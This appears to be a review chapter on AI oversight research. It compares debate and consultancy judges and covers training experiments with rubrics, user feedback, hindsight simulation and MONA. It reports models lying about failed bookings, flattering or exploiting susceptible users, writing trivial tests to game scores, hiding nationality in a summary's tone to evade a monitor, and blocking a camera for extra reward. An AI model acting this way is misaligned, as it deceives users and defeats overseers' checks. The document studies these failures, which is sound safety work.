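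Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can often ask it questions. In the standard version, the researchers tell the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. The judge's accuracy is then

½ · P(judge agrees | consultant is right) + ½ · P(judge disagrees | consultant is wrong)

so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

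#### When the judge can't see the evidence

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to choose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters and consultants could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as genuine or not.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
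|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate helped both kinds of judge more than consultancy did. Human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the finished debate.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and using the one that a model standing in for the judge rated highest. This made judges more accurate in debates, because debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants won more often, but judges became less accurate.

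Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that in Khan and colleagues' results, judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. An AI judge scored 92.5% when it could read the whole story and 76% with debate. Debate therefore seems to have worked mainly by giving the judge evidence from the story.

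#### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the same model or weaker ones judged. Debate beat consultancy across these tasks. When only the debaters could read the source text, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than without help.

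When judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. On text questions of this kind, debate significantly helped GPT-3.5 but not Gemini 1.0 Pro, and it made Gemini 1.5 Pro worse when the model judged debates between copies of itself. In a sample of logic questions that a judge got wrong, the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this.

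Consultants in these tests defended the wrong answer half the time, much more often than a good model would choose to. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* compares consultancy to everyday use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Kenton and colleagues made the comparison more realistic by looking only at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen. On text questions without a hidden source, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time.

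A judge who always agreed with that consultant would be 84% accurate and would catch none of its mistakes. The real judges came close to this, because they agreed with the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they were slightly less accurate when the model had chosen the right answer but much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one. Overall accuracy can hide the benefit of catching more wrong answers, which matters most when the verdicts are used for training.

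#### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model proposed a solution, a critic was free to agree or disagree with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the judge's score improved when the judge heard from the critic as well as the proposer. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

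| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Abstract puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Abstract puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance. Where the critic helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In these pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less for itself once it had the critic's opinion. Brown and colleagues saw similar deference to their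 expert's note.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique would take less work and be about as good. But Elasky and colleagues based their explanation on a comparison of only five pairs. They also chose tasks whose answers a program could check, so the results may not apply to subjects such as creative writing.

For the shop, a critic would be most useful if it gave the contractor a claim he could test, such as "the patch fails if a customer requests a refund twice." If it said only "the patch looks unreliable," he would have to trust the critic.

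#### When the judge already has an opinion

Judges often start with their own beliefs, some of which are wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 correctly 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. They chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

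The rise in accuracy after debate is statistically significant. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups of that size, the final accuracy after debate isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from random guessing, and the nine-point gap between the groups could be due to chance. Debate probably corrected some of these judges' mistakes, but it didn't make them reliable.

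Results for AI judges were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% accuracy after debate, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that change could be due to chance. The stronger models were usually right before they read anything, which left little room for improvement.

The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, debate slightly reinforced whichever belief it held, while consultancy weakened it. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the judge began with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it began with a false one. Judges that simply deferred to the consultant, who was wrong half the time, would show the same pattern.

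Using several judges helped more when the judges were people than when they were AI models. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy was 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. Discussing the debate with one another didn't make people any more accurate.

Discussion among AI judges could spread errors. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they abandoned correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%, so discussion was more likely to correct a mistake. Requiring three copies of the same model to agree reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%.

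## Training experiments that compare kinds of feedback

An evaluator that judges a fixed set of answers well may still fail once an agent trains against it, as the tampering detector did with the apple-collecting agents. The most direct evidence of how easily an evaluator can be manipulated therefore comes from experiments that train a model on one kind of feedback and then check its behaviour against a separate standard.

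### Sympathetic rubrics

Developers who write rubrics for chatbots often want kindness as well as accuracy. To see how a judge applies such rubrics, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, from a catalogue of values found in real conversations between people and AI systems. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that rewarded it and one that rewarded its opposite. The instructions to Claude didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it anyway. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric favoured answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

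The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, separately on each rubric. For each request, the model wrote a group of answers and an AI judge scored them. The training signal for an answer was

(its score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores

If an evaluator is equally generous to every answer, the generosity therefore cancels out, as a trainer's rising standard does in COACH. But a slight preference for agreeable answers keeps pushing the model towards them.

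After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested each version on about 3,300 messages and counted how often it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Models trained on the sympathetic rubrics failed 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for the opposite rubrics and 37.89% for a neutral one. The gap between the sympathetic rubrics and their opposites grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when training ended.

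By the end of training, the sympathetic rubric had produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. The largest gaps were for supportiveness (5.98 points), narrative integrity (4.66) and social harmony (3.97). A rubric for "user compliance", which penalised any correction of the user's claims, had a gap of only 3.73. But each rubric had one training run, so some differences between individual values may be due to chance.

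These averages don't show how much harm an ordinary rubric does, because the researchers chose the values with a procedure that searched for those most likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. When they tried 20 random values, the gaps went in both directions. The 2.95-point difference is also between opposite rubrics, and the sympathetic ones added only about two points to the neutral rate. Larger models or other training methods might respond differently.

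The judge in this experiment had nothing to gain and took no part in the conversations, so the bias came from its criteria. The contractor's flat fee wouldn't prevent the same bias if the shop asked him whether each patch "affirms the programmer's approach".

### Training on users' approval

Developers can also train a model directly on whether users liked its replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), five months before OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Experimenting on real users would have been costly and possibly unethical, so language models played the users and gave the ratings. Most of the experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well at the start. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the model to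 produce more like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones.

In one task, a user asked the chatbot to make a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. In other tasks it learned to encourage harmful choices that users were considering, or to agree with their political views, however extreme. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and they also appeared in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters.

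#### Aiming at the most susceptible users

In a counselling task, the chatbot received a short description of each user. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. The descriptions of this minority suggested that they depended on the chatbot and were easy to persuade. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while continuing to give everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target them when the descriptions didn't describe them as gullible.

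Paid annotators can be misled too, but an agent usually knows nothing about the annotator who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user, by contrast, reveals a great deal during a conversation. Information about a user can affect a model even without further training. In a separate experiment with 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a one-paragraph user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

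#### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the counselling task, even when such examples made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the problem harder to detect. The problem was already hard to detect with those tests, since the trained model scored about the same as the original when only 2% of users were susceptible.

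The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, and none was clearly the best. Filtering often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter had no stake in the ratings, but it could only remove behaviour it classified as harmful, and the users' ratings still rewarded anything else that hid the failure.

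Reading the chatbot's reasoning might have helped. When the researchers let a trained model reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, but it also quite often described a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user. Here too, the reasoning was more useful for raising suspicion than for ruling it out.

#### Larger models and safety training

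In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of these tasks with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. The researchers measured how much more harmful the models' replies to these users were than their replies to the others.

In the counselling task, larger models exploited susceptible users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. A correlation of −1 would mean that every larger model exploited them less than every smaller one. In the other two tasks, on general advice and political questions, larger models tended to exploit them more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. The researchers then gradually made the advice task more like counselling. Larger models stopped being more exploitative when the instructions described the chatbot as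 a therapist. They became less exploitative than smaller ones only after the researchers also removed differences in writing style that revealed which users wanted validation.

Larger models therefore seem better both at following instructions that call for caution and at noticing who wants to hear agreement. But size alone didn't protect users in the counselling task, where two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited susceptible users about as much as the smallest chat models did. The chat models' behaviour before training also predicted their later behaviour poorly. Three of them showed no measurable exploitation at first, but one ended up worse than the smallest models.

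These results are less worrying than the original ones, perhaps partly because the training methods differed. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a model could learn only from behaviour it already produced fairly often. The 2024 method selected the best and worst from a pool of 160 conversations, which gave a rare harmful reply a better chance of influencing training.

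### When the agent can't tell who wants validation

An agent can target susceptible users only if it can recognise them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens when it can't. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to talk with simulated users about their problems, and rewarded it according to how the users felt at the end. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of such users from 0% to 50%.

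The researchers tested the trained models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of them by people whom the forum had judged to be at fault. The original model told 34% of the people judged at fault that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users hardly changed that figure, but each additional ten percentage points of such users in training raised it by three to four points.

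The model could have become worse at recognising fault, or simply more willing to take the poster's side. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory:

discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of blameless posters the model endorses, F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The original model had H at 61% and F at 34%, for a discrimination of about 0.69 and a threshold of 0.07. The published trends imply that when half of the training users wanted validation, H rose to about 79% and F to about 50%. Discrimination rose slightly, to about 0.81, but the threshold fell to −0.39. The model still distinguished between the two groups but was more willing to endorse both.

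The lower threshold for endorsement also affected posters who had asked the model to tell them if they were in the wrong. Among posters at fault, endorsement rose by an average of 11 percentage points for those who made this request and 13 for those who made no request. When the training conversations stated what each user wanted, the model learned to tailor its endorsements to those goals instead. It endorsed at least 96% of posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than the original model with at-fault posters who stated other goals.

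The problem remained when Zhang and colleagues replaced the users' feelings with ratings from a separate AI judge. The judge read the whole conversation but didn't know what the users privately wanted, and its rubric didn't include agreement. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, training with 50% rather than 0% validation-seeking users still made a difference of 13 points, compared with 17 when the users' feelings supplied the reward. The judge could see how users reacted, and probably took a pleased user as a sign of a good conversation. An evaluator may have to score replies without seeing users' reactions if it is to be independent of their preferences.

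The researchers tested six empathetic chatbots released by other groups. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six also endorsed them more often than the models they were built from did. The chatbots differ from those models in several ways, so this comparison can't show what caused the increase. The researchers predicted the effect in two of the six before testing them, but only one clearly showed it.

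In all these experiments, language models played the users, and they may be poor substitutes for people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic than the people they talked to, and that simulated users were more sycophantic still. The simulated users' sycophancy also rose sharply after the opening message, while people's rose only gently. The training experiments are good evidence that training can exploit a susceptible group if one exists, but weak evidence of how quickly this would happen with real users.

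### Scoring after the consequences

A customer who rates shopping advice before buying has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the adviser has just influenced that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), which shows evaluators the likely consequences before they rate the advice.

Let U(s) be the value of the customer's decision if the true state of the world is s. A rating based on foresight estimates

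Σ_s b(s | conversation) · U(s)

where b(s | conversation) is how likely the customer thinks s is after talking to the chatbot. A rating based on hindsight instead estimates

Σ_s P(s) · U(s)

where P(s) comes from a simulator that hasn't read the conversation.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none on sale has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The chatbot falsely says that one of the televisions has 8K resolution, and the customer is 90% sure this is true. The customer therefore expects buying it to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and rates the false answer higher than an honest one that leads to no purchase. In hindsight, the false answer is worth −1 and the honest one 0.

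In the experiments, a chatbot based on a Llama model with 7 or 8 billion parameters could see a table of products and their features, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger Llama model played the customer, chose whether to buy, and compared pairs of conversations either immediately or after learning how the purchase had turned out. Each task (shopping, restaurants or course advice) supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. Customers' satisfaction rose during training with both kinds of feedback, but the real value of their decisions rose only with hindsight feedback and fell with immediate feedback.

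*RLHS* also includes a study in which 200 people each received a product requirement, such as 8K resolution, and talked to one of two trained chatbots. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Value in the table is on a scale from −1 to 1. A suitable purchase scores lower if a cheaper suitable option was available.

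| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Decisions regretted | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly the same, so a company that relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The people in the study hadn't supplied the training feedback, so the results aren't limited to simulated customers' tastes. But the participants' needs were imaginary, they had no money at stake, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance.

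*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that ordinary RLHF can make a model less truthful. When the model had no information about a feature, deceptive claims rose from 20.9% of cases before training to 84.5% afterwards. When it had unfavourable information about the feature, they rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. No other group seems to have replicated the hindsight method, so the evidence that it solves the problem comes from a single research group.

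One advantage of simulated hindsight over waiting for real consequences is that it can reveal facts customers might never have found out. The Claude users who acted on false beliefs and remained satisfied might have given different ratings if they had seen the facts. But the simulation requires those facts. The shopping task had a table listing every feature of every product, while no such table exists for most advice about careers or relationships.

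Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to deceive, because the chatbot's words don't affect what the simulator predicts. The chatbot can't change the prediction for a given purchase, but it can still influence which purchase the customer makes. If the simulator overrates one brand, training will favour advice that leads customers to buy it.

### Approving each step before its results are known

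*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach. Its method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, keeps real outcomes out of the training signal as far as possible. As in decoupled approval, an overseer scores each step by its likely consequences, and training uses only that score for the step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise

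reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA instead maximises

immediate reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them because the overseer thinks each step is promising. It gains nothing from a step whose only benefit is to raise later scores. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this claim, showing that an agent trained by MONA has an incentive to control its current situation and scores but not its future ones, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

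#### An agent that writes its own tests

In one coding experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. An AI judge scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for how thoroughly they covered the task. The program's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed.

Suppose a thorough set of tests and a trivial one both earn 0.9 because all their tests are correct. The agent's program then passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the first reward, giving 1.5 for the thorough tests and 1.9 for the trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the first step earns 0.9 in either case, so the agent has no reason to make the tests easier.

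The researchers scored both methods the same way and ran each ten times. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so a useless program could pass them. It earned high scores but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The agent trained with MONA earned lower scores but wrote better programs, even though the judge couldn't detect the trick.

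MONA wouldn't stop the agent from cheating within a single step. After writing thorough tests, the agent could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Sycophancy can also occur within a single reply, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't fix it. They suggest making the steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate each one accurately. The agent could also explain each step before the overseer scores it, which is compatible with MONA but gives the agent another way to win undeserved approval.

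#### How hacking returned

Another experiment shows why the overseer should avoid using outcomes. The agent summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided each case from its own summary. In the invented data, nationality determined the correct decision, so an agent that used it would score higher. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to signal nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality hardly ever penalised the agent. With MONA, nationality no longer affected the decisions.

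The researchers then changed how the overseer judged a summary. A copy of the model that didn't learn during training made the loan decision, and the result became the summary's approval score. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality. Training still optimized only one step, but the approval score now rewarded whatever produced a good outcome.

MONA offers a range of safer options. The most cautious overseer asks whether a step would help if the overseer had to finish the task. A less cautious one predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. As the overseer's approval depends more on actual results, MONA becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning, until the two are the same.

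#### The cost in capability

An agent trained with MONA won't learn an excellent strategy if its overseer can't see why the strategy is good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA can still produce superhuman agents, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one, but they expect its agents to perform worse wherever outcomes are a reliable measure. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

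The quality of the approval also matters. In one grid world, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can earn a second reward by blocking a camera and pushing in another box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the data that the original researchers released for this task. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and collected the extra reward in 91.5% of cases, and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

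Heath then trained new agents using approval from simple models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best of these agents never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence that MONA stays safe with imperfect approval. Heath acknowledges this and leaves longer training runs for future work.

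### What the evaluator knows and what the agent can influence

The experiments used different models, tasks and measures, so their results can't establish which kind of feedback is best. But the experiments differ clearly in what the evaluator knows when it gives a score, and in how the agent can raise that score without behaving better.

| Feedback | What the evaluator knows | How the agent can gain an undeserved score |
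|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic rubric | The request and the reply | By agreeing with the user, if the rubric rewards it |
| Users' approval | What users notice during the conversation | By flattering or misleading users, especially susceptible ones |
| Simulated hindsight | The conversation and a simulated outcome | By steering users towards outcomes the simulator overrates |
| Far-sighted approval | The current step and its likely usefulness | By making the current step look more promising than it is |

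The experiments on hindsight and far-sighted approval seem to support opposite conclusions about whether feedback should depend on outcomes, but the source of error differed between them. In the shopping task, the customer's prediction was wrong and the simulated outcome was right, so revealing the outcome helped. Letting the outcome influence approval did harm in the loan task because the outcome rewarded the use of nationality, which made it a bad standard. Farquhar and colleagues cite the shopping experiments and argue that, for future superhuman systems, it would be safer to rely on foresight and deal with single-step cheating in other ways.

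The choice therefore depends on whether developers trust the evaluator's predictions more than their own measure of success. If the contractor can't tell from the code whether refunds still work, the shop could run a week of imaginary orders and show him the resulting bank balances before he scores the patch. But if the simulation counts double charges by reading the log, a patch that hides them from the log will look successful. Over a longer task, an agent trained on this count could also learn to change the log first and leave the payment code alone.
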